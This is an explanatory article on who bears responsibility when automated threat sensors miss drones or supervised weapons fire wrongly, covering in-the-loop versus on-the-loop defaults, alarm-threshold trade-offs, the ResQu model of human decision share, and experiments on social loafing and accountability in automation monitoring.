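# Responsibility in human-machine teams: who answers when an automated sensor misses a threat or a supervised weapon fires

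## Who is in a human-machine team, and what can each member answer for?

A human-machine team consists of people and automated systems that share a task, such as watching for threats and deciding whether to fire. Even a radar and the person reading its screen form a team. In recent years, machines have taken over more of the work. A decision aid is software that classifies, ranks or recommends, but leaves the final choice to a person. A supervised weapon does some or all of the finding, aiming and firing, while a person can approve or stop it.

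Investigators have more places to begin when a human-machine team shoots the wrong person than when a lone sentry does. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026), asks who answers when faulty pattern recognition leads a weapon to attack the wrong people. He lists the engineers, the company employing them, the commander who deployed the weapon and the state that sanctioned it. Nicholas Carroll, writing in The Forge, an Australian defence publication, adds the operator who approves a strike because the software reported high confidence and time was short. Carroll also allows that perhaps none of them is answerable. Both writers start from a weapon that hits the wrong target, but the same question arises when a sensor misses a real threat.

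### A base, a classifier and a gun

In a hypothetical example, a military base on the edge of a town uses a radar and a camera to monitor the sky. A program called a classifier labels each object they detect as a threat or harmless. A gun is mounted on a mast by the fence.

The operator sits in a control room 200 kilometres away and watches this base and a few others over a video link. The duty officer is on the base, runs the shift and knows which friendly aircraft are due. The maintainer keeps the sensors, the gun and the link working. The base commander had the system installed and decides how many people run it and under what rules. The contractor wrote the classifier and chose the score at which it raises an alarm.

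At ten past two one morning, the radar picks up a small object 1,200 metres out, flying towards the fence at 20 metres a second. It will arrive in one minute. Drawing on earlier research on automation, Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, divide a human-machine team's work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A person, a machine or both together can do any stage.

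The radar and the camera handle detection. The camera turns and films a dark blob. The maintainer's earlier work also affects this stage, because a dirty lens gives a worse picture. The classifier does most of the analysis. After 15 seconds it scores the blob 72 out of 100, above the alarm threshold of 60, so an alert appears on the operator's screen. The operator can also study the raw video, and the duty officer can check the list of expected flights. The operator then chooses whether to fire or hold. The object is now 900 metres away and the gun must fire before it comes within 300, which leaves 30 seconds. If the order is to fire, the gun carries it out, aiming and shooting without further help.

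The contractor and the base commander do nothing at all that night. They made their choices months earlier, and those choices affect every stage.

### What happens when the operator does nothing

With a human in the loop, the gun fires only if a person approves, while with a human on the loop, it fires unless a person stops it. This default determines what the system does if the operator doesn't answer an alert or the link fails. Douer and Meyer treat it as the only real difference between the two arrangements. In their model, the operator has the last word either way and can even order fire at an object that the classifier has labeled harmless.

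That default determines which kind of failure results when the operator is absent. A miss is the team's failure to detect or act on a real threat. A wrongful engagement is an attack on a person or object that should not have been attacked, including friendly fire.

| The object | Classifier's label | Operator silent, in the loop | Operator silent, on the loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile drone | Threat | Gun holds: a miss | Gun fires: correct |
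| Hostile drone | Harmless | Gun holds: a miss | Gun holds: a miss |
| Police drone | Threat | Gun holds: correct | Gun fires: wrongful engagement |
| Police drone | Harmless | Gun holds: correct | Gun holds: correct |

Putting the human on the loop makes the gun quicker to fire at whatever the classifier flags, but it does not help with a hostile drone that the classifier labels harmless, a case that is easy to overlook. The gun can also receive the same silence from an operator who has decided to let it fire and from one whose link has just gone dead. A designer may therefore want the gun to fire on silence while the link works and hold fire when the link drops.

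The U.S. Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classifies weapons by who selects the target. It defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon can select and engage targets by itself, but operators can step in and end an engagement. Noah Tan, in Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, matches these roughly to in the loop and on the loop. The match is inexact because a homing missile that nobody can recall after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if an operator chose what it would hit.

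The same hardware can run with an operator in the loop or on the loop. Tan gives the example of the Altius drone, which its maker, Anduril, has marketed with an operator on the loop, although the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on each target. So the base commander in the example could move the operator from in the loop to on the loop by changing the settings and issuing a new standing order. The 2023 directive would do little to prevent this, because it exempts operator-supervised weapons from its special senior review when they defend a manned base against urgent or massed attacks and select only materiel targets, such as drones. A gun meant to select people as targets would need that review.

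American doctrine may be moving in the same direction. Targeting principles approved in April 2026 describe humans as initiating actions today and envisage systems in which AI initiates them while humans monitor, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report on NDTV. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

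### Trading misses for wrongful engagements

Setting the alarm to go off more readily would also cause more false alarms, because threats and harmless objects can look alike. A large bird at dusk can look more like a drone than some drones do. Signal detection theory, the standard mathematics for this problem, describes the classifier's scores for each kind of object with a bell curve. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations, is the detection sensitivity, or d'. A higher d' means that the classifier tells threats from non-threats better.

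If the classifier's rescaled scores average 0 for harmless objects and 2 for threats, with a standard deviation of 1 for each group, then d' is 2. With the alarm threshold halfway between the averages, at 1, the classifier misses 16% of threats and raises a false alarm on 16% of harmless objects. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 reduces misses to 7% but increases false alarms to 31%.

Lowering the threshold is a worse trade when threats are rare. If 10 of every 1,000 objects are hostile, it cuts expected misses from 1.6 to 0.7 but raises expected false alarms from 157 to 305. Each false alarm interrupts an operator in the loop, who can dismiss it, but leads to a wrongful engagement if an operator on the loop stays silent.

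Whether the change is worth making depends on how bad each mistake is. If p is the share of objects that are hostile, the best threshold for a gun that fires on every alarm is the score at which

likelihood ratio = (1 − p)/p × (cost of a wrongful engagement)/(cost of a miss).

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable that score is for a threat than for a harmless object. At a score of 1 the ratio is 1, so with p at 0.01 the halfway threshold is best only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a wrongful engagement. At a threshold of 0.5 the ratio is about 0.37, and a miss must be about 270 times as bad. How much worse a miss is must be a value judgement, because sensor data can't determine it, and Douer and Meyer note that a system's designers and operators may judge differently. At the invented base the contractor chose the threshold, so an engineer who may never have visited decided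 how many birds and police drones the gun would fire at to stop one attack.

Only better discrimination reduces both errors at once. If d' rises to 3, a threshold halfway between the signal and noise means brings each error rate down to 7%. A better classifier can improve discrimination, and so can cleaning the lens.

### Four senses of "responsible"

On another night the lens is dirty, and the classifier gives a hostile drone a score of 55, five points below the alarm threshold. The operator is looking at a different base. The drone destroys a parked aircraft, and everyone agrees that somebody was responsible.

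People who talk about "responsibility" in a human-machine team may mean different things by the word. Building on the work of the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart, Porter, Ryan and colleagues separate four senses of it in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023). *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm and human-AI military teams, lists the same four as everyday questions. The question for role responsibility, for example, is whose duty it was to do something.

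Role responsibility covers the tasks and duties that come with a position before anything happens. For example, the maintainer must clean the lens every week, and the operator must answer each alert within 30 seconds. The classifier has the task of raising alarms, but Porter and colleagues hold that it cannot have duties, because it is not a legal person and cannot choose to act otherwise. They also say that a reasonable assignment should be clear, suit the context, be achievable with the person's abilities and support, and not clash with the person's other duties. A duty to watch four bases at once without a break is unreasonable even if the commander words it clearly, because it is not achievable.

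Causal responsibility covers what actually shaped the outcome. Porter and colleagues suggest asking whether something was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. The dirty lens, the threshold of 60 and the operator's attention being elsewhere make up such a set. Without the dirt, or with a threshold of 50, an alert would have drawn the operator's attention back, and an operator already watching the video might have fired without an alert. All three were therefore causes, as was the classifier's low score, though the test does not rank them.

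Legal responsibility means being liable to punishment or discipline, or to pay compensation. In common-law countries, a crime generally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, such as intention or recklessness. Negligence requires a duty of care, a breach of it, and harm that the breach caused and that falls within the scope of the duty. Suppose the gun makes the opposite error and shoots down a farmer's crop-spraying drone, and the debris injures the farmer. To win a negligence claim against the contractor, the farmer would have to prove, among other things, that the contractor took less care than a reasonable developer would have, perhaps by never testing the classifier on farm drones. If the contractor had tested with proper care, the claim would fail, even though its software helped to cause the injury.

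Moral responsibility means being a fair target of blame or praise. Porter and colleagues require that the person was a cause of the outcome, could practically have chosen otherwise and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. Blame also requires that the person failed in a duty or took less care than others may expect. A maintainer who skipped cleaning the lens to go home early, knowing what dirt does to the scores, meets every condition. The operator, under orders to cover four bases, had much less choice. The commander who gave those orders had more choice, and could have foreseen the result if they had received warnings about staffing.

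These senses of responsibility overlap but are not the same. A person must normally have helped to cause a harm to be liable or blameworthy for it, although an employer can be liable for an employee's wrong without having contributed to it. Causing a harm is not sufficient for either liability or blame. *What's my role?* (Ryan, Porter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an automated system that warns a car's safety driver of a collision too late, and a driver who then intervenes too late. The system helped to cause the crash but cannot be liable or blameworthy, while the driver can be both. Philosophers speak of a responsibility gap when there is no fair target of blame but it still seems that there should be one.

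### How duties become unclear

Role responsibility is the only one of the four that people can settle in advance, and it goes wrong in recognisable ways. Ryan and colleagues give analysts a list of prompts for finding faults such as missing, duplicated, misassigned and overloaded duties. Three situations matter most for a base under threat.

Sometimes nobody holds the duty. *Models for responsibility assignment*, a work on how responsibilities fail in organisations that depend on technology, attributes this mostly to designers who plan for normal operation and overlook exceptions. At the invented base, the manual assumes clear weather. When fog blocks the camera's view, no one is responsible for telling the operator that a screen with no detections may not mean the sky is empty.

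Sometimes two people each think the other is responsible. The operator assumes that the duty officer, who has the list of expected flights, will call if the object is friendly. The duty officer assumes that the operator, who controls the gun, will ask before firing. Neither assumption is foolish, but neither person checks with the other, and the gun shoots down a police drone.

Real bases face similar confusion over their rules. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2026) draws on visits to ten American military sites that had experienced drone incursions. It found more than 20 Pentagon documents on counter-drone systems, some of them contradictory. US law gives certain "covered" sites special powers to act against drones, and in 2018 the Pentagon delegated the list of those sites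 to the military services. By May 2025, its policy office and the services were keeping separate lists that did not match. Every base kept its basic right of self-defence against a hostile act or clear hostile intent, but a drone that only loiters may show neither.

Sometimes a person has a duty without the power to carry it out. Douer and Meyer call roles without enough authority "responsibility-authority double binds". The duty officer at the invented base must protect it but has no override authority (the recognised right to cancel or replace another's decision) and can only telephone a control room where nobody answers. Navy officials told the Inspector General's evaluators that the guards at one shipbuilding site were contractors, and that the law on covered sites did not allow contractors to operate counter-drone systems, so the site could be covered and still have no guard authorised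 to operate them.

Formal authority may not be enough either. An operator who has full authority to override the gun still has little real power over the result when facing three simultaneous alerts with 30 seconds to respond. One can try to measure how much power the operator has.

The Pentagon has since tried to fix this. In January 2026, it said it had given base commanders wider authority the month before (DefenseScoop, 2026). A September memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gives every hurdle in approving counter-drone equipment a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for escalation (ExecutiveGov, *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*). Under the November version, officials must also record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). That should help where nobody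 used to be responsible for a request. But the September memo did not change the rules on operational use, and giving each approval an owner and a deadline would not by itself let a contractor's guard switch on a jammer.

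## How much of the decision does the human operator really make?

In an example by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, an operator sits in an isolated room and presses a button to let a weapon fire whenever a light comes on. A human is in the loop, but the operator knows only that the light is on, and a simple circuit could do the job. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) uses the example to show that a person can have the final say over every shot and still contribute almost nothing to the decision. An operator who ignored the light and judged each target through a window would make the whole decision. Most operators are somewhere in between, and Douer and Meyer's Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) model estimates how much they contribute.

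### The operator's share in bits

The model relies on entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory. Its unit is the bit. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that nearly always lands heads has much less, because anyone who guesses heads will seldom be wrong, and a coin that always lands heads has none. For two outcomes with probabilities p and 1 − p, the entropy is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

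Let Y be the decision aid's label for an object and Z be whether the team engages it. H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the gun will fire, for someone who hasn't seen the label. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, once that person has seen it. The human share is

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z).

The operator's share is zero if the label always determines whether the gun fires, because no uncertainty remains, and 100% if the label doesn't help predict whether it fires, because all the uncertainty remains. Douer and Meyer derive this measure from a general formula that covers everything the machine measures, infers and recommends. The simpler version is enough for an aid that gives one of two labels and leaves the action to a person.

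Suppose the classifier at the invented base labels 1,000 objects over several months, and the operator decides every case.

| Classifier's label | Objects | Operator engages | Operator holds | Entropy of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat | 200 | 190 | 10 | 0.286 bits |
| Harmless | 800 | 8 | 792 | 0.081 bits |
| Either | 1,000 | 198 | 802 | 0.718 bits |

The bottom row gives H(Z), 0.718 bits. H(Z|Y) is the average of the entropies for each label, weighted by how often the label occurs: 0.2 × 0.286 + 0.8 × 0.081 = 0.122 bits. The human share is 0.122 / 0.718, or about 17%. The operator made all 1,000 decisions but went against the label in only 18, so anyone who knew the labels could have predicted nearly every decision.

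*From Formulation to Articulation* (2026), which discusses how mathematicians should credit AI, argues that a percentage split between human and machine has no stable meaning unless one specifies what it measures. In ResQu, the 17% is the share of the uncertainty about firing that remains once the label is known. It does not mean that the human makes 17% of the decisions, contributes 17% of the effort or bears 17% of the blame.

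The share also doesn't measure how good the operator's decisions are. Those 18 departures count the same whether they corrected 18 of the classifier's errors or introduced 18 new ones. An operator who decided every object by coin toss would score 100%, and one who always did the opposite of the label would score zero. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) instead evaluates an assisted person by the expected loss from their decisions, which is probably closer to what a base commander cares about.

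### What makes the share rise or fall

While a system is still being designed, there are no operator decisions to count, so Douer and Meyer calculate what an ideal operator would do. This operator knows exactly how reliable the aid is and optimally combines its label with their own observations.

Suppose 20% of objects are hostile and the aid flags 69% of those, along with 7% of harmless objects. An alarm raises the probability that an object is hostile from 20% to about 72%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 8%. The ideal operator should therefore use two thresholds, firing on fairly weak evidence after an alarm but only on strong evidence when there is no alarm.

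Researchers who study automation call acting on an alarm "compliance", and treating silence as an all-clear and getting on with other work "reliance". An operator worn down by false alarms may stop complying but still assume that nothing is there when the screen is quiet. At the base, too much compliance leads to wrongful engagements, and too much reliance leads to misses because the operator stops looking for the drones that the classifier overlooks.

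If the operator and the aid weigh errors in the same way, the operator's share of the decision depends mainly on the ratio of their detection sensitivities (d'). Douer and Meyer find that this share is below 20% when the aid's d' is more than twice the operator's, and close to zero when it is more than three times the operator's. When the aid's d' is less than a third of the operator's, the operator makes almost the whole decision. When the two are equally sensitive, the operator's share is 40% to 60% if both have a high d'. It rises to 60% to 80% if both have a low d', because a weak aid adds so little that operators have to rely on their own judgement, however poor.

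Differences in values can matter even when the aid detects threats much better than the operator does. In one of Douer and Meyer's cases, the aid is three times as sensitive as the operator. The operator's share is under 10% if both would fire at about the same likelihood ratio, but it rises to 40% or 50% if the operator's threshold is more than ten times higher or lower than the aid's. A contractor who is very worried about misses might set the alarm threshold at the base so low that birds cause most of the alerts. The operator would then have to tell the birds from the drones, and would therefore decide much more, although nobody had changed the operator's duties or authority.

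The model gives the same share to an operator in the loop and one on the loop, since both have the same information and final say, but people don't seem to behave that way. *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (Saad and Meyer, 2025) reports a detection experiment with 400 participants in which those who supervised an automated decision-maker contributed less than those whom the automation only advised. If operators respond similarly, a base commander who moves them from in the loop to on the loop may reduce their influence even though they keep the same screen and right to override.

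### What students did with a red and a green light

Real people are not ideal operators, so Douer and Meyer tested the model on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. Each student played a factory inspector and saw a series of rectangles representing items. Short rectangles tended to represent intact items and long ones defective items, but the two groups overlapped, so students could not be certain from length alone. A small square showed the aid's classification, red for defective and green for intact. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

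Douer and Meyer varied the overlap to give half of the students a sensitivity (d') of 1 and the other half a d' of 2.3. Every student did 100 trials with each of two aids, one at each sensitivity, and half of the trials were for practice. The better aid caught 87% of defects and wrongly flagged 13% of sound items, compared with 69% and 31% for the weaker one.

| Student's d' | Aid's d' | Ideal human share | Actual human share | Best possible joint d' | Actual joint d' |
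|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 69% | 77% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 1 | 2.3 | 12% | 46% | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 2.3 | 1 | 87% | 85% | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| 2.3 | 2.3 | 47% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.6 |

The predictions were fairly close except when less accurate students had the accurate aid. Those students should have contributed 12% but contributed 46%. Their joint d' was 2.0, below the aid's own 2.3, so they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and copying the light.

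They could tell that the aid was good and rated it well above the weaker one. But they also rated their own ability at 4.5 out of 7 on average, not far below the accurate students' 5.3. Douer and Meyer attribute the result to overconfidence. This is the reverse of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice or lack of an alert without adequate checking. The extra human influence made the team perform worse in this case, which is a good reason not to treat a high human share as desirable in itself.

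Accurate students with the weaker aid reached only 2.1, although the rectangles should have allowed them 2.3 without help. The experiment had no unaided trials, so it can't show whether the aid misled them or they misjudged some lengths. Random misjudgements would also inflate the measured share, because the formula counts any behaviour that the label doesn't predict as a human contribution.

A second experiment tested the prediction about differing values. Thirty other students, all with a d' of 1, used two aids that each had a d' of 2.3. One aid's threshold suited the students' payoffs. The other's was so low that it caught 99.6% of defects but also flagged 65% of sound items. Its red light was correct only about half the time, while its green light was correct 99% of the time.

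An ideal student would have contributed 12% to the decision with the first aid and 73% with the oversensitive one. The actual shares were 43% and 85%, so the students took over more of the decision when the aid's threshold didn't match their payoffs. Their compliance with the oversensitive aid was nearly ideal, since they treated a red light as weak evidence and checked the rectangle, but they relied far too little on its green light. An ideal student would almost never have rejected an item under a green light, but a person using the students' average cutoff would reject about one in seven of the sound items that the aid had cleared. The equivalent at the base would be firing at birds that an extremely cautious classifier had labelled harmless.

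Across the six group averages in the two experiments, the correlation between ideal and actual shares was 0.98. A correlation can be that high even when one of the six averages is 34 percentage points too high. The students also learned after every trial whether they had been right, while an operator watching a distant speck may never find out what it was.

### A cheese factory with an almost perfect alarm

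*Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) applied the model to a cheese factory in Israel. The factory has 30 milk tanks, each with a sensor that alerts the control room when the tank is empty. The operator then presses a button that flushes the tank with detergent. About once a month, one of the sensors short-circuits and reports that a full tank is empty. If the operator presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk, and about five minutes later the production line starts to release a green product.

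Each tank empties 4.8 times a day on average, so an alert is true 99.975% of the time. Operators can often remember whether they filled a tank recently, and they estimated that they would be right about its contents 90% of the time. That is not accurate enough to help, because even when an operator believes the tank is full, the alert is about 99.8% likely to be true.

Flushing a full tank costs about 5,040 shekels, and leaving the control room to check an empty one costs 750. Even for an operator who doubts the alert, the expected cost is about 11 shekels for flushing and about 748 for checking. The cheapest policy is therefore to flush after every alert. Under that policy, the alert completely determines the action, and the operator's share of the decision is zero.

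Douer and colleagues described several incidents to five members of staff. In one, an operator trusted a false alert and ruined 10,000 shekels' worth of milk. The control-room operator among the five thought the person in the story had little responsibility for the loss. The shift supervisor thought the person was fully responsible, and the finance chief, the quality manager and a production worker largely agreed. In another incident, the operator doubted an alert, went to check and found it was true. The supervisor, the finance chief and the production worker also held the operator responsible for the delay this caused.

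Douer and colleagues acknowledge that five answers are anecdotal, and Douer and Meyer later compared actors with observers in a separate study. Still, the supervisor had a point about the ruined milk. In the story, the supervisor had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank lasts about four hours, so a phone call to the supervisor would have shown that the alert was false. The calculation compared only flushing the tank with climbing up to look, and left out phone calls. But 30 tanks produce about 144 alerts a day, and no operator could call the supervisor about all of them. The calculated value of zero is a fair average over all alerts, but it doesn't settle whether the operator should have called about this one.

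### Judging a single event

Entropy requires a distribution of outcomes, but a single incident has only one label and one action. Therefore, *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (Douer and Meyer, 2023) proposes two other measures for investigators. One estimates how much of the information behind a decision came from the person, and the other estimates how reasonable the decision was.

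Their worked example uses the aid described earlier, which has a d' of 2, and an operator with a d' of 1.5. The aid flags an object, but what the operator sees strongly suggests that it is not a signal. The probability that the object is a signal is 72% based on the aid's evidence alone, 1% based on the operator's alone, and 8% based on both.

The first measure compares how far the combined belief lies from the aid's belief and from the operator's, using the Jensen-Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The combined belief is 0.58 from the aid's and 0.16 from the operator's, so the human share of the information is 0.58 / (0.58 + 0.16), or about 79%. The operator supplied most of the information despite being the weaker detector, because this observation was very informative.

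The operator rejects the object, which turns out to be a signal. With the example's payoffs, rejecting had an expected value of 7.6 and accepting had one of −8.4, so the operator made the right choice but was unlucky. At the base, this would be a missed threat to which the operator contributed a great deal despite acting reasonably.

For decisions that were not the best available, Douer and Meyer score reasonableness as

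e^(expected value of the chosen action − expected value of the best action).

The best action scores 1, and accepting the object in the example scores almost zero. But the second score depends on the units used for the payoffs. Dividing all the payoffs by 100 raises it to 0.85, even though the situation is the same. An investigator can safely use the formula to determine which action had the higher expected value, but should be wary of any score between 0 and 1. The investigator would also need to know what the operator saw and how strongly it suggested a threat, and few records will contain this information.

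### Where the assumptions fail

ResQu also assumes that the operator, the aid and the surroundings stay much the same over the period it averages. An operator's attention at ten past two in the morning may not match the average for the month. Task difficulty also matters. Participants in *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* were more likely to seek automated help on hard tasks and were more influenced by it, and unreliable help could worsen their performance. An operator may therefore rely on the classifier most in fog, when it is also likely to be least accurate.

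Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, extended the approach to situations that change while a person is deciding. In their model, even a very sensitive aid is unlikely to change an opinion that a skilled operator has already formed. But the operator's causal responsibility depends so strongly on their own detection ability, which fatigue can reduce, that Saad and Meyer describe a "Responsibility Cliff". An operator's role in the decision might therefore shrink from large to very small over a shift, even with the same orders and equipment.

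The calculations for weapons also assume that the person and the machine make independent observations, for instance because one uses visible light and the other uses radar. If so, an operator with a d' of 1.5 and an aid with a d' of 2 could reach a joint d' of at most 2.5, the square root of 1.5² + 2². But at the invented base, the operator watches video from the same camera that feeds the classifier. A dirty lens spoils the picture for both, and the operator's agreement with the classifier is then weaker evidence than it seems. A call from the duty officer about expected flights would be much better evidence.

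Douer and Meyer assume that the system detects every object and can only misclassify it, which may be the most serious gap for a report of a missed threat. A drone that the radar never picks up isn't among the 1,000 objects in the table, so the measure can't capture anyone's contribution to missing it.

### A small share of the decision

A low average share does not excuse an operator's decision in a particular case. Suppose the duty officer phones to say that the approaching drone belongs to the police, and the operator approves the shot anyway. The operator would be equally to blame whether their average share over the past few months was 17% or 2%. If it was 17%, the other 83% goes to the automation, but the contractor, the maintainer and the commander shaped what the automation did through their earlier choices. ResQu has no separate entry for them because it divides the decision only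 between the operator and the automation.

Douer and Meyer want designers and regulators to use their measure, though they don't claim that it settles legal or moral responsibility. They worry that people may have to answer for results they barely influenced. As machines improve, they argue that one must choose between letting the machines act with very little human involvement and accepting worse performance to keep people involved. Keeping a person beside a far better machine may satisfy a regulation while adding no real value.

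A low share alone doesn't show that, because entropy doesn't measure what is at stake in each decision. Suppose the operator in the worked example had never fired at an object labelled harmless, and had held fire on only 10 of the 200 labelled as threats. The human share would fall from 17% to 8%, but if those ten objects were police drones, the operator would have prevented ten wrongful engagements.

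## How do people behave when it is unclear who is responsible?

The ResQu model takes an operator's behaviour as given, but operators' beliefs about their responsibility can change that behaviour before anything goes wrong. At the invented base, the operator and the duty officer can both watch the video for drones the classifier misses. If each assumes the other is watching closely, both may watch less.

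To find out whether unclear responsibility makes people check a machine less, an experimenter has to keep the machine the same and change only who must answer for the result. Few researchers have done this. Most have changed the machine instead, for example by adding a decision aid or making one less reliable. In those experiments, people may check less because they trust the machine, even if they have no doubt about who is responsible.

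### Two people watching one machine

Engineers make equipment safer by duplicating parts. If a part fails one time in ten, two independent parts will both fail only one time in a hundred. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, tested whether the same is true of people. Their 36 participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. One task was to monitor an automated system that made 144 diagnoses. Participants could check each diagnosis by opening two sensor readings. Some did this alone. The experimenters told the others that a partner at the next workstation had the same task, that both were responsible for it and that only the team's result would count.

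| Who is checking | Diagnoses fully checked, out of 144 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 78% |
| One person with a partner | 85 | 59% |
| Both partners combined | 125 | 87% |
| Two independent people, each checking as if alone (calculated) | 137 | 95% |

The drop from 112 checks to 85 was statistically significant, and having a partner accounted for about 13% of the variation between participants (partial η² = 0.13). The pairs' combined total was lower than expected from the engineers' arithmetic and not significantly higher than one person's. With so few participants, a modest gain could have gone undetected, so the experiment doesn't prove that a second person is useless.

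Psychologists call this social loafing, which means putting less effort into a shared task than into the same task alone. Participants with a partner reported about as much motivation as the others, so loafing needn't be laziness. If a partner will probably catch the error anyway and nobody will know who checked, one more check achieves little. *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), an earlier experiment with 46 participants, found that people who believed a crewmate shared the monitoring checked less and were more likely to overlook failures than people working alone.

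The automation in the 2016 experiment never failed, so a skipped check had no consequences. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments that also measured how many failures people found. Participants who shared the monitoring and expected only a team evaluation found 25% fewer failures than participants working alone, and even the partners' combined results were no better than one person's. Participants who had a partner but expected individual feedback monitored about as well as those working alone, and together the partners found more failures than one person did. Because both groups had partners and differed in what each person expected to answer for, this is the best evidence that the way people share responsibility can itself cause misses.

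In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka describes a study in which crews of two did no better than individuals at catching an automated aid's errors. Its 144 students flew a simulated aircraft, 48 of them alone and the rest in crews. The aid announced events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. On average, participants missed 1.85 of the unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the wrong instructions. Telling them that they must verify every instruction also made no significant difference. However, the co-pilots had 75 multiplication problems to work on as well, so they may have been too busy to help.

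Loafing seems to depend on having a good partner. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (2024) reports that earlier researchers found no loafing when the partner was only moderately reliable, and that people sometimes work harder to make up for a poor one. The operator at the base may therefore watch less closely when the duty officer has an excellent record.

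Participants in all of these experiments knew that they shared responsibility, whereas an operator and a duty officer can each believe that the other is solely responsible. Research on ordinary jobs comes closer to this confusion. Tubre and Collins (2000), in *Jackson and Schuler (1985) Revisited*, pooled earlier studies and found a modest correlation between uncertainty about what a role requires and worse performance. The correlation can't show which came first, since managers may also give weak performers less clear instructions.

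### Having to explain a decision

People can have a duty without expecting anyone to ask how they carried it out. The master's thesis *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) therefore separates responsibility, which is an obligation, from accountability, which is being prepared to explain one's actions to someone. Wilkins found only two published experiments on accountability in people working with automation.

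Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) varied what participants had to answer for and counted two kinds of error. An omission error is failing to respond to a problem because an automated aid didn't report it, and a commission error is following the aid when it is wrong. Wilkins reports that accountability reduced both.

The other experiment is closer to the decision at the base. Shah and Bliss (2017), in *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, gave 52 students a simulated combat identification task and an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students whom the experimenters held accountable. Accountability seems to have made them more careful with bad advice, as an operator should be when the classifier is less reliable in fog.

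In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots trained on highly computerised aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making some of the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Perhaps most pilots already expect to answer for a flight, so being told so by an experimenter adds little. Careful people may both check more and feel more accountable, in which case the feeling may not cause the checking.

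Wilkins then tested accountability without a supervisor in the room. Forty people played a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, while Wilkins told the other half that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed significantly in how many resources they shared with the partner and in both players' scores, but not in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. Telling people that nobody is collecting data may also remove their reason to try, so the differences are probably larger than expecting an interview would produce alone.

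### When the partner is a machine

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, tested whether people engage in social loafing when they work with a robot. They asked 42 students to search 320 pictures of circuit boards for faults. Some students worked alone. Others believed that a robot arm had already inspected the boards, and saw a red mark at each fault it had supposedly found. The marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, but in the last quarter five faults had no mark.

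Students working alone found 4.23 of those five faults on average and missed 0.77, while those working after the robot found 3.30 and missed 1.70 (r = 0.29, a modest effect). The reported p-value of 0.029 matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would narrowly miss significance at the usual 0.05 threshold. The researchers had predicted the direction beforehand, so a one-sided test is defensible, but the result needs to be replicated with a larger sample.

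The students who missed more faults did not appear to be slacking. Both groups uncovered about 90% of each picture, spent similar amounts of time searching, and said they felt responsible for the task. Cymek and her co-authors suggest that students working after the robot looked at the faults without really taking them in. Other researchers have seen something similar in pilots, most of whom looked at a display of the autopilot's mode without noticing that the mode was wrong. A record showing that the operator had the right camera open would not prove to an investigator at the base that the operator was paying attention, and asking whether the operator felt responsible might not help either.

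The experiment can't show that shared responsibility caused the extra misses. By the last quarter, the students working after the robot had seen it mark 72 faults correctly and had good reason to trust it. The students working alone also had more practice, because they had to find every fault themselves. An experimenter could separate these explanations by giving everyone the same marks and telling only some people that they alone would answer for the final result.

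Skitka's NASA report also includes a study in which eighty students flew the same kind of simulation, and only the automation differed: half had the aid and half did not. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, compared with 0.18 for those without it. Yet the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events compared with 84%. Removing the aid would have prevented the misses that came from relying on it, but would have caused more errors on other events.

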